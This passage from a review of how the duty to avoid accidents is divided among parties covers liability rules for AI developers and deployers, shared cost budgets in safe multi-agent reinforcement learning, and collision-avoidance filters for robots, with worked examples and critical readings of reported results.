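Companies that build general AI models and companies that adapt them for customers can also rely on each other's caution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider's safety training benefits every firm, but only the firms suffer when the chatbot misbehaves, for example by giving unqualified legal advice. The provider profits from safety only through the access fees it negotiates, which don't cover the whole benefit, so it may invest too little. But competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

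*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak rules that apply only to the adapting firms can reduce safety. In that model, suitable standards for both the provider and the adapting firms let each side commit to safety, and they work better than no regulation. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to how the earlier model treats safety costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for either side raises investment, although a strict one lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market. It covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

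Competing developers also depend on each other's caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry. A purely self-interested firm will then cut corners, because most of the damage falls on its competitors.

Several proposals for AI liability resemble the least-cost avoider principle. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will invest too little. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step is liable for the result, but the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not. As under the last clear chance doctrine, the designer can rely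 on the supervisor.

Juries may complicate such schemes by blaming the AI system, which cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes mock jurors who assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the system, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. If the company absorbs the system's share, as an employer does for an employee, the company pays for 55 per cent. If part of the system's share goes to the victim instead, the victim receives less compensation.

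### What each remedy requires someone to observe

A remedy works only if a court or regulator can observe what it depends on.

| Remedy | What someone must observe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Least-cost avoider | Both parties' actual costs of care | After an accident |
| Fixed shares of the loss | Who was involved | After an accident |
| Last clear chance | Who could have acted last, and whether acting would have helped | After an accident |
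| Negligence standard | Whether each party met the standard | After an accident |
| Shares based on care, as in Di and colleagues' model | How careful each party was | After an accident |
| Fine for lack of care | Whether each party took care | Whether or not an accident happens |
| Repayment of precautions | Who took care, what it cost and whether it was needed | Also when no accident happens |

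Fixed shares require the least information but weaken the incentive to take care. If each party in Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's example always paid half of the harm, it would act only when its cost was below 33, and the average total cost would be 56 instead of 50. To choose the best shares, the regulator would still need to know how costs are distributed.

A fine requires the same general knowledge of costs, but nobody has to find out what care would have cost a particular party. However, someone must monitor conduct all the time. For instance, a camera can record a car's speed but not whether its driver was paying attention.

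Repayment requires the most information. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa doubt that a court could establish whether a motorist who slowed down really prevented an accident, or what slowing down cost. They consider the rule more practical for rescues and some industrial accidents. A robot's log could show that it had waited and for how long, but its owner would usually supply the value of the delay, and the owner gains by overstating it. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 2 claimed a cost factor of 3 instead of 1. Agent 1, moving first, would then take half a unit and pay 0.375 to agent 2, whose true loss would be 0.125.

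In mixed traffic, an inspector can test a vehicle's sensors before it goes on the road but can't test how attentive a driver will be on a particular day. Rules that depend on observable care will therefore put more pressure on the manufacturer than on human drivers. In Di and colleagues' model, such pressure makes automated vehicles more careful and human drivers less careful.

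## Simulated learning agents with a common cost budget

Fines and liability rules change what a careless party expects to pay. A designer who trains agents by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulation, can intervene earlier by changing the rewards they learn from. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or electricity use above a cap. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a budget.

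### Training on reward minus a penalty

The usual method, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain, turns the budget into a penalty. At each step the agent learns from

r − λc,

where r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ is a multiplier that rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Ordinary learning algorithms can work with this number as if it were any other reward. As with a common price, the agent may break the limit until λ has settled, and if λ starts too high, it learns slowly.

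When several agents share a budget, the simplest extension subtracts the same λc from every agent's reward. An agent that acts cautiously then bears the lost reward alone, while every agent benefits from the lower penalty. This is the structure of Varian's model, and it creates the same incentive to free-ride.

The standard methods for several agents avoid the question of who should bear a shared limit through their assumptions. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two of these methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. In their model, all agents receive the same reward, so none gains at another's expense. Each agent also has its own costs and limits, so whoever sets the limits has already divided the burden. In MACPO, the agents update one after another, in steps small enough to keep every cost within its limit. Gu and colleagues prove that the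 ideal version of this procedure never lowers the team's reward or breaks a limit, but agents that use neural networks can only approximate it.

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, compare individual cost limits with a single limit for the whole team. They set the individual limits by dividing the team's limit equally, so a team limit of 30 would become 5 for each of six agents. They do this only to keep the comparison fair. In simulations of rovers that had to avoid collisions, the team limit gave better results as the number of rovers grew. A team limit lets one rover offset another's higher cost, but doesn't determine which rover will do so.

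An equal penalty can also give agents the wrong signal. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) simulates three robots that push one large package past obstacles. If the package is about to hit something, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, all three change course and the package can get stuck. SafeDiSTL instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin over the whole run, and divides each new penalty in those proportions.

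With one obstacle, robots trained with SafeDiSTL delivered the package without touching anything in 35.6 per cent of tests, compared with 7.0 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and none for MACPO. Both of these standard safe methods did worse than training with no penalty, which succeeded in 8.8 per cent. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate fell to 3.5 per cent. Its advantage may not come entirely from dividing the penalty, because it also penalized a violation only when it was worse than any earlier one in the run, while the other safe methods penalized violations at every step.

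An agent's influence on a violation also differs from the loss it suffers by avoiding it. In the corridor, either robot can prevent the collision by waiting, so influence gives no reason to make the robot that loses 1 wait rather than the one that loses 3. Zheng and colleagues note that their measure also ignores direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share of the penalty as one that pushes towards it. Kushwaha and colleagues describe assigning responsibility for safety violations among learning agents as an open problem.

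### Responsibility shares

Cao and colleagues address the losses directly. Their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), keeps one multiplier for the shared limit but gives each agent its own share of the penalty. Agent i learns from the effective reward

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc,

where N is the number of agents and ρᵢ is agent i's responsibility share. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. If all are equal, Nρᵢ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary penalized reward. With several shared limits, each has its own multiplier and its own set of shares.

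In the two-agent example, agent i's multiplier for the limit becomes 2λρᵢ, so the shares fix the ratio between the agents' multipliers, as Rosen's weights do. A larger share corresponds to a smaller weight. With equal shares, λ settles at 0.75 and the burdens are 0.25 and 0.75. If agent 1's share rises to three quarters, λ settles at 1 and each burden is 0.5. Total use is 1 in both cases, but the total cost rises from 0.375 to 0.5.

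Cao and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. Their theorem assumes that each agent's reward is concave in its own choice, the shared costs are convex, a weighted form of strong monotonicity holds, and the same constraints bind throughout. Each set of positive shares then gives exactly one normalized equilibrium, which moves smoothly as the shares change. The multiplier adjusts to keep every binding cost at its budget, but social welfare, here the sum of the agents' original rewards, can still change. Wherever its slope with respect to the shares isn't zero, a small shift of responsibility in the right direction raises it.

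Whether equal shares can be improved on depends on the game. In the two-agent example they give the lowest total cost, because each agent's cost depends only on its own amount. One of the examples in the LiRA paper has the same property. In it, several agents must together give up a fixed amount, and each gives up exactly its share and loses half the square of that share. Equal shares are best if all losses count equally, but if there are two agents and one's loss counts three times as much as the other's, that agent should bear a quarter and the other three quarters.

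Unequal shares help without such weights when the agents affect one another's rewards. In the paper's second example, two agents each want one unit of two different resources, but only one unit of each is available. Agent 1 gains when agent 2 uses the first resource and loses when agent 2 uses the second. Agent 1's use of each resource has the opposite effect on agent 2. Total welfare is highest, at −0.375, when agent 1 bears three quarters of the burden for the first resource and one quarter for the second. Equal shares give −0.5. Rosen's weights can't produce this outcome because they use one ratio for all constraints.

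### Choosing the shares during training

The theorem describes agents that have reached an equilibrium, but a designer has to set the shares while the agents are still learning. LiRA sets them using trial runs. It saves the current state of all the learners, makes several copies, and trains each copy for a few updates under the current shares. It then measures the total reward the copies earn and estimates how changing the shares would affect that total. Finally, it adjusts the shares slightly in the direction that should raise the total, discards the copies, and continues training the real learners from the saved state.

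Shares affect the result by changing what an agent learns from a given batch of experience and, through the changed policy, what experience it collects for the next update. The second effect can't appear until an agent has updated once, so the shortest trial that includes both has two updates. The estimate has one term for each effect. The second term compares each copy's total reward with the other copies' average, which reduces random noise without biasing the estimate.

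The trials measure reward but not cost. In the electricity task described below, the multiplier also stays fixed during a trial. A shift of responsibility towards an agent that responds weakly to the penalty could therefore score well simply because the group becomes less careful. The multiplier corrects this only later, in the real training.

LiRA also needs a coordinator that can copy every learner, read every reward and restart the simulation from a saved point. That is possible for one company training a fleet, but not for competing firms. Each learner's share of the penalty is the same in every situation, so a building can't carry more of it at peak hours than at night. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that neural networks violate the assumptions of the equilibrium theorem.

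### Results on four tasks

The experiments cover four simulated tasks:

- In CityLearn, three buildings control their cooling and other energy devices. Each earns reward for comfortable temperatures, and the shared cost is the district's electricity use above a cap.
- In MABIM, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product. Two shared limits apply to the cost of rejected orders, one for each of two links between a warehouse and a store.
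- In Harvest, seven agents collect a common resource under one shared cost limit.
- In MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on the rate of safety events.

Cao and colleagues compare LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, or six for MetaDrive. A seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a training run. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation across seeds after each ± sign.

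| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn: welfare (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn: use above cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM: welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM: first rejection cost (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
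| MABIM: second rejection cost (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: welfare | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: shared cost | 68 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive: welfare | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive: events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

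LiRA has the highest average welfare in all four tasks. Its gain over equal shares is 14 per cent in CityLearn, 0.8 per cent in MABIM, 18 per cent in Harvest and 29 per cent in MetaDrive. In MetaDrive, the gain over separate multipliers is only 5 per cent. In CityLearn, the separate multipliers start equal and all respond to the same district cost, so they stay equal and give the same result as equal shares.

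The results vary widely, and there are few runs. If the runs are treated as independent, each gain over equal shares is only 1.0 to 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to establish any single gain. The methods used matching seeds, so a seed-by-seed comparison might be more precise, and four gains are less likely to be luck than one. The pattern is encouraging, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

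Average costs can also hide breaches. The CityLearn average is just under the budget, but the standard deviation over three runs is 7.48, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget by more than 4 kWh. The same calculation shows that at least one of the six LiRA runs in MetaDrive exceeded the limit on safety events. Equal shares can hide breaches too.

Only CityLearn resembles the situation in the theorem, where welfare changes while a binding cost stays in place. In MABIM, the first rejection cost is about 5 per cent over its limit with LiRA and 6 per cent over with equal shares, so no method found an outcome within the limits. In Harvest, the agents use only about half the budget, and LiRA's higher welfare comes with a higher cost. When the cost stays below the budget, the multiplier falls to zero, leaving no penalty to divide. Any effect of the shares in Harvest must therefore come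 from earlier in training, when the multiplier was still positive.

The CityLearn result depends heavily on the number of updates in a trial, the number of copies, and the step size for changing the shares. The main configuration uses 2 updates, 8 copies and a step of 0.05. Cao and colleagues changed one setting at a time on the same three seeds.

| Change from the main setting | Welfare (thousands) | Use above cap (kWh) |
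|---|---|---|
| None | −14.51 ± 1.66 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| 3 updates | −18.13 ± 4.42 | 29.34 ± 4.67 |
| 4 updates | −19.03 ± 8.39 | 31.52 ± 4.20 |
| 4 copies | −16.02 ± 4.05 | 28.91 ± 4.02 |
| 12 copies | −16.68 ± 3.87 | 29.12 ± 2.38 |
| Step of 0.025 | −20.67 ± 7.14 | 32.97 ± 5.65 |
| Step of 0.10 | −15.78 ± 3.76 | 32.75 ± 12.50 |

Three of the six variants did worse than equal shares, and all six exceeded the budget on average. More copies should make the estimate more accurate, yet twelve copies did worse than eight, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the main setting's lead. A new user of LiRA would have to find good settings for each task, and a poor choice could be worse than not adjusting the shares.

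### What the three buildings did

Cao and colleagues follow the buildings through one test run of 719 hourly steps, about a month. With equal shares, Building 1 was too cold for 314 of these steps and Building 2 for 232, while Building 3 was too warm for 318. LiRA moved responsibility from Building 3 to Buildings 1 and 2.

| Building | Learned share | Change in electricity use (kWh) | Change in reward |
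|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 | +4,430 |
| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 | +480 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 | −30 |

The larger penalty made Buildings 1 and 2 cool less, so both saved electricity and became more comfortable. Building 1 was now too cold for 269 steps and Building 2 for 164. Building 1 gained by far the most because it had started much colder. Building 2 gained about 810 from being less cold but lost 340 from being too warm at other times. Building 3 also cooled less, although its share had fallen by a third, and ended up about as comfortable as before. The district's use above the cap fell from 25.4 to 23.8 kWh.

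The learned shares are easy to interpret here, since the penalty falls mainly on the buildings that can save electricity at no loss. But hardly any building bore a burden. Compared with equal shares, the two buildings with the most responsibility gained, and the third lost almost nothing, so the run doesn't show what LiRA would do if every building had to accept some discomfort. In both cases, the final policies also kept the use above the cap within the budget of 28.76, with room to spare. The total gain, about 4,880, was twice the average over the three seeds.

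Overcooling is against a building's own interest, so an agent that had learned its task well would have stopped it without a penalty. Training lasted only 3,600 steps, with 30 rounds of ten 12-step updates. Each round had 120 steps of real training, and LiRA's trials used another 288. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting half-trained policies. To test this, one could train agents with equal shares until they stop overcooling, then see whether different shares still help.

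LiRA maximizes total reward, regardless of how it is distributed. If Building 3 had lost 4,000 while Building 1 gained 4,430, the result would still have been an improvement by LiRA's measure. Adding up rewards also requires them to be comparable. This is reasonable for profits in MABIM, but less clearly so for comfort in different people's homes, where the same temperature deviation may matter much more to someone who is ill.

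### Making the balance itself a constraint

A designer who cares how work is distributed among agents can impose a limit on that distribution. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, do this with a method also called Fair-GNE. They simulate three agents with different skills who resuscitate a patient in hospital. The agents must place a board under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. All three receive the same reward for progress. The shared constraint requires Jain's fairness index, applied to the number of tasks each agent completes, to reach a chosen target. A multiplier rises while the index is below the target.

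For three agents with workloads w₁, w₂ and w₃, the index is

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)² / (3(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)).

It is 1 if all agents do the same number of tasks and one third if one agent does them all. Workloads of three, two and one tasks give 0.857, which just meets the strictest target in the experiments, 0.85.

With that target, the index averaged 0.89 over three seeds and the team succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes. Without any fairness penalty, the index was 0.33, meaning one agent did practically all the tasks, and the success rate was 83 per cent. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that fairness need not reduce performance. However, teams trained with a fixed penalty for imbalance succeeded in 95 to 96 per cent of episodes, also with an index of 0.33. The balanced team failed about three times as often as those teams. In a second set of results, averaged over five runs, the index reached 0.93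 and the success rate was again 86 per cent. Teams trained with fixed penalties were more balanced than in the first set, with an index of up to 0.47, and succeeded in up to 90 per cent of episodes.

Looser targets worked less well. With a target of 0.75, the index in the first set averaged 0.44, yet 95 per cent of episodes reportedly met the target. These figures can't describe the same episodes, because if 95 per cent had reached 0.75, the average would have been at least 0.71. Ekpo and colleagues define the 95 per cent rate as how often the target is met during training, so it doesn't show that the finished team meets it.

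A count of tasks is also a crude measure of burden. A round of chest compressions counts as much as picking up a mask, and walking across the room isn't counted. Since all three agents receive the same reward, an agent that does every task is no worse off than its idle teammates. The constraint is useful if the agents represent nurses who get tired, but the rewards don't include their fatigue.

### Free-riding that agents learn

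Free-riding requires a private cost of effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models each agent's payoff as a reward that all agents share, minus the cost of the agent's own effort. For two agents in a symmetric game, the paper defines the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between their expected costs of effort at an equilibrium, so δ is zero if both make the same effort.

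In the simplest example, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them contributes, and an agent that contributes loses 0.4. If agent 1 always contributes, agent 2 does best by never contributing, which gives an equilibrium with δ close to 0.4. A second equilibrium reverses the roles. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each agent contributes at random with the same probability.

Qu and colleagues change the agents' objective. A strategically risk-averse agent judges an action by how badly it could turn out if its partner behaved somewhat worse than expected. An imaginary adversary chooses the partner's behaviour to do as much damage as possible, but incurs a penalty for departing from what the partner really does. The penalty shrinks as the agent's risk aversion, τ, increases. The model also assumes that agents sometimes choose at random, so even a reliable partner fails now and then.

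Suppose the partner contributes 95 per cent of the time. An agent then gets 0.6 for certain if it contributes and 0.95 on average if it does nothing. For an agent with τ = 1, doing nothing is worth 0.92, well above the 0.6 from contributing. With τ = 5 it is worth only 0.575, so the agent contributes. Risk aversion affects the free-rider most because an agent that does nothing has the most to lose if its partner doesn't contribute.

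The general theorem covers symmetric games with two agents and a finite number of actions. If the risk aversion τ is greater than C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how randomly the agents choose, no equilibrium has a degree of free-riding above δ. This bound on free-riding shrinks in proportion to 1/√τ, so quadrupling the risk aversion halves it. In the simple example, the change is sudden. At a certain level of risk aversion, the two lopsided equilibria merge with the symmetric one, leaving a single equilibrium.

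This result is less attractive if one contribution is enough. In the example, the agents together receive 1.6 if one contributes and 1.2 if both do, so the lopsided equilibria are the efficient ones. The corridor has the same structure if "contribute" means "wait". Two very risk-averse robots would both wait most of the time, which is safe but gets neither through. The definition of δ also doesn't distinguish a free-rider from an agent that does less because its partner can do the work at lower cost. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both agents have the same costs.

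When agents' efforts add up, some risk aversion can help everyone. Qu and colleagues give the example of two robots that push an object towards a target, where each robot's payoff falls as it uses more force. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, because it ignores the benefit to the other. Both would be best off if each supplied two fifths. Risk aversion makes them push harder, which raises their payoffs up to that point and then lowers them. Once each supplies more than about 47 per cent, they are worse off than without risk aversion.

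For larger problems, Qu and colleagues train each agent alongside an adversarial network. They compare this method, SRPO, with ordinary independent learning. In a small kitchen game, two agents share a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. With independent learning, one agent always ended up working while the other stood still. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, two that had both learned to stand still achieved nothing. Agents trained with SRPO both worked, earned more, and did equally well with new partners. As risk aversion increased, free-riding disappeared. Making the agents' choices more random, a simpler remedy from earlier work, did not remove it.

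In a game of tag with two chasers, SRPO did slightly worse than independent learning with familiar partners but much better with new partners and against a new runner. It also gave steadier results with new partners in a reduced version of the card game Hanabi. In the last test, pairs of small language models discussed school mathematics problems for three rounds. SRPO raised the proportion of problems that both models answered correctly in all six pairings, by between 3 and 19 per cent. The largest increase was from 0.711 to 0.848.

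These tests show that the agents cope better with unfamiliar partners. The evidence on free-riding, as Qu and colleagues define it, comes mainly from the kitchen game, which penalizes each agent for its own effort. In a discussion between language models, a wrong answer may come from a partner's error as easily as from its lack of effort, and SRPO protects against both in the same way.

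## Robot controllers that divide the duty to avoid collisions

A penalty during training makes collisions rarer, but it can't stop a trained robot from taking an unsafe action. Engineers therefore often add a safety filter, a controller that checks each intended action and changes it as little as needed to keep the robots safe. When two robots are about to collide, either one can often prevent it by changing its action, so the design of the filter also determines which one gives way.

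### From a minimum distance to a limit on speed

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let h be the gap between them minus 1 metre, so that h is positive while they are safely apart and zero at the limit. The filter acts before h reaches zero, by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

With γ = 0.5 per second and a gap of 3 metres, h is 2, so the robots may approach each other at no more than 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second at a gap of 2 metres and to zero at 1 metre, so robots that start at least 1 metre apart and obey the condition never come closer than that.

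Engineers call h a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robots have an action that meets this condition. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026), which infers from observed interactions how much each agent gives way, explains that such a function keeps a system from approaching the limit faster than an allowed rate. A robot with weak brakes may have no action that meets the condition when it is moving fast and close to another robot, and the guarantee then fails.

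The condition also avoids the convexity problem of collision avoidance. At any given moment it is a linear inequality in the robots' velocities, so the permitted velocities form a convex set even though the safe positions don't. But the filter accounts for only the present moment, so it can lead robots into a deadlock.

Many robots control their acceleration and can't change speed instantly. For these robots, engineers apply the condition twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + λ₁h, which is positive while the robots are closing slowly enough, and require dψ/dt ≥ −λ₂ψ so that ψ doesn't fall too fast. This second condition involves the accelerations, which the robots can choose.

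### How weights move the correction

Let both robots want to drive at 1 metre per second when they are 3 metres apart. They would close at 2 metres per second, but the limit is 1, so together they must slow down by 1. If robot i slows by dᵢ, a weighted filter minimizes

w₁d₁² + w₂d₂², subject to d₁ + d₂ ≥ 1.

The solution is d₁ = w₂/(w₁ + w₂) and d₂ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so the robot with the higher weight slows down less. In the table, each pair lists robot 1's figure first, speeds are in metres per second, and a minus sign means the robot reverses.

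| Weights | Reductions at 3 metres | Speeds at 3 metres | Speeds at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 and −0.8 |

With weights of 3 and 1, this is the two-agent example again, and the reductions at 3 metres are its variational equilibrium.

The weights affect the outcome as well as the speed, as the last column shows. With equal weights, the robots slow almost to a stop 1 metre apart, and neither gets through. With unequal weights, robot 2 eventually starts to reverse, and robot 1 follows it out of the corridor. This happens at a gap of about 2.3 metres with weights of 3 and 1, and at about 2.8 metres with weights of 9 and 1. A filter with equal weights therefore makes both robots wait, which is safe but isn't an equilibrium of the corridor game.

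### Splitting the limit between separate controllers

A central computer can solve this problem for both robots at once, but robots that compute their own actions each need their own condition. The usual solution is to split the permitted closing speed, so that at 3 metres each robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. Their combined speed then never exceeds 1 metre per second, even if the robots can't communicate. However, neither robot can use the other's unused share. If robot 2 stands still to unload, robot 1 must still keep to 0.5 metres per second, although 1 would be safe.

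Equal shares are the common default, but they suit only similar robots. Suppose two robots must slow by a combined 1 metre per second. If robot 2 carries a heavy load and can slow by only 0.3, it cannot make its half of the correction, even though robot 1 could easily do the remaining 0.7. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the shares on how strongly each robot can accelerate in the direction that separates the pair. A car-like robot can't move sideways, so it may get a smaller share than a robot that can move in any direction. The method also limits a share when the robot could not physically carry it out.

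When both local conditions hold, the joint condition also holds. Kim and colleagues report more completed tasks and fewer safety violations than with earlier methods, in simulations with up to 30 robots and hardware tests with five. But their method only makes it less likely that a robot has no permitted action left, so violations remain possible. The method also divides the duty using the information the controllers have about each robot's abilities, so a robot that understated its ability would receive a smaller share.

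### Shares that follow current risk

Shares can also change during an encounter. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, add up the risk that each robot faces from all the others, based on positions, speeds and random errors in movement. If two robots' totals are R₁ and R₂, robot 1 gets the share R₂/(R₁ + R₂) of the permitted approach. They call this a responsibility share, but a larger share gives a robot more freedom to move. The robot facing more risk therefore bears more of the burden of avoiding a collision. If its risk is three times its neighbour's, it may use only a quarter of the permitted approach.

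The shares always add up to 1, which is enough to prove safety at a chosen confidence level if every robot can meet its own condition. In 50 simulated motorway merges with three cars each, all pairs of cars stayed more than the required 5 metres apart. In a second simulation, six robots swapped places 4.7 per cent sooner than with fixed equal shares. The two robots caught in the middle received very small shares and stopped, and the others moved round them.

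The six robots also finished in 402 seconds, compared with 617 under central control. The central controller minimized the correction at each moment, not the total time. Its slower finish suggests that a small correction now can prolong a conflict, but it does not show that separate controllers are better in general.

The rule does not help in the corridor, because two robots that meet alone pose the same risk to each other under this formula and so always receive equal shares. The formula also adds a large constant to every pairwise risk to keep it positive, and a larger constant brings all shares closer to one half. A designer who chooses the constant only to avoid negative numbers therefore also affects how the burden is divided.

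Since the shares depend on observed movement, a robot can't get a better share through a false report. But the proof assumes that both robots calculate the same shares and keep to them.

### Giving each duty to one robot

When every robot enforces every limit that involves it, the robots can correct too much. Suppose each robot in the corridor calculates its correction as if the other will hold its speed. Each makes the full correction of 1 and stops, though they are still 3 metres apart. Each then detects a stationary neighbour and speeds up again, and the cycle repeats.

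*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making at least one robot in each pair responsible for keeping the two apart. A central program estimates how much each robot would have to change its acceleration to keep the pair safe by itself. It then chooses the assignment that minimizes the sum of the squared changes. In a simulation, all 100 robots reached their goals in 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds when each robot enforced all its own limits.

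This comparison is with robots that both make the full correction, which is wasteful. In the corridor, the sum of the squared corrections is 2 in that case, 1 if one robot makes the full correction alone, and 0.5 if they share it equally. The advantage over robots that each make half the correction could therefore be much smaller or disappear.

The program has no condition linking one pair of robots to another, so the best assignment gives each duty to whichever robot in the pair has the lower estimated control effort. This is the least-cost avoider principle, with control effort as the cost. A loaded robot and an empty one with equally good brakes have the same estimated effort, however urgent the package is.

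Autenrieb and colleagues prove that the robots never collide if two conditions hold. First, each responsible robot must be able to meet all its duties at once. A robot between two others in a corridor may be unable to, because one duty requires it to move forward and the other back. The assignment doesn't account for this conflict, since it evaluates each duty separately. Second, no neighbour may accelerate towards the responsible robot more than that robot's controller allows for. The controller must therefore not assume that the neighbour will make half of the correction, because the neighbour no longer has that duty. The simulation ignored limits on acceleration, so it did not test the first condition under realistic limits.

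*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) had already proposed a version without a central program. Neighbouring robots exchange bids based on their estimated effort, and the robot with the lower bid takes the duty, up to a maximum number of duties per robot. Any two robots that are dangerously close must both enforce the limit. In simulations with 3, 8 and 20 robots in a 6-by-6-metre square, the robots kept their distance. The paper gives no figures for effort and does not compare the method with other ways to divide the duty.

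This auction has no payments, so a robot can avoid a duty by inflating its bid. It can also bid infinity to signal that it is physically unable to make the correction. If only one robot in a pair does this, the other gets the duty. If both do, both must enforce the limit until one can do so alone, which brings back the unnecessary corrections.

Honest bids can have a similar effect. If each robot expects the other to hold its course, then the harder a robot intends to accelerate towards the other, the higher its estimated cost. The duty then goes to the robot that was driving more gently.

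### Bidding for the right of way

Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, add payments. When the intended actions of several robots would break the safety condition, the robots bid for "avoidance credit". The credits add up to 1, and a robot with more credit makes less of the correction. If cᵢ is robot i's credit and S is the total correction required, robot i must supply

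(1 − cᵢ)S / (n − 1),

where n is the number of robots in the auction. With two robots, a robot with three quarters of the credit makes a quarter of the correction. With more robots, the formula limits what the auction can achieve. Even a robot with no credit supplies only 1/(n − 1) of the correction, which is a third for four robots, so the auction can't give the whole duty to one robot that could easily perform it.

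Each bid states a price per unit of credit and a maximum amount. The bids with the highest prices win, and each winner pays for the credit that the others would have won without it, at the prices they bid. Under this rule, an honest bid is weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the others bid. With honest bids, the auction also divides the credit to give the highest total value, and no robot has to reveal its full preferences.

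The two-agent example shows how the payment discourages exaggeration. Suppose each agent values credit by how much it reduces the agent's loss. Honest bids give agent 1 a credit of 0.75 and agent 2 a credit of 0.25, and both agents bid a price of 0.75. If agent 2 overstates its value and wins half of the credit, its loss falls by 0.156. But it must pay 0.188 for the additional 0.25 of credit it takes from agent 1, at 0.75 per unit, so it ends up worse off.

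Corbin and colleagues tested the auction with four small robots that drove at a constant speed and could only steer. Robot 1 met the other three one after another. The comparison was the plain filter with equal weights. Effort is the total corrective turning, in radians.

| Robot | Encounters | Effort with plain filter | Effort with auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.201 | 3.395 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.610 | 1.664 |
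| 3 | 1 | 1.713 | 2.147 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.178 | 3.458 |
| Total | | 10.702 | 10.664 |

The robots kept their distance with both controllers, and total effort hardly changed. The auction cut robot 1's effort by 35 per cent, because its credit rose from 0.50 in the first encounter to 0.71 in the second and 0.92 in the third. These credit values follow from the researchers' formula, which multiplies the value a robot places on credit by eight after each encounter. Against a robot with no earlier encounters, the winning credit is 0.5 + 0.1 × n × ln 8, where n is the number of earlier encounters. The experiment shows that the robots can safely divide the effort unevenly, but not that real owners would value credit in this way.

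Whether the new division is fairer is also debatable. With the plain filter, robot 1 turned about 1.7 radians per encounter, much like the others, and had the highest total only because it met more robots. With the auction, robot 4 turned more in total than robot 1, because robot 1 had already given way to two other robots.

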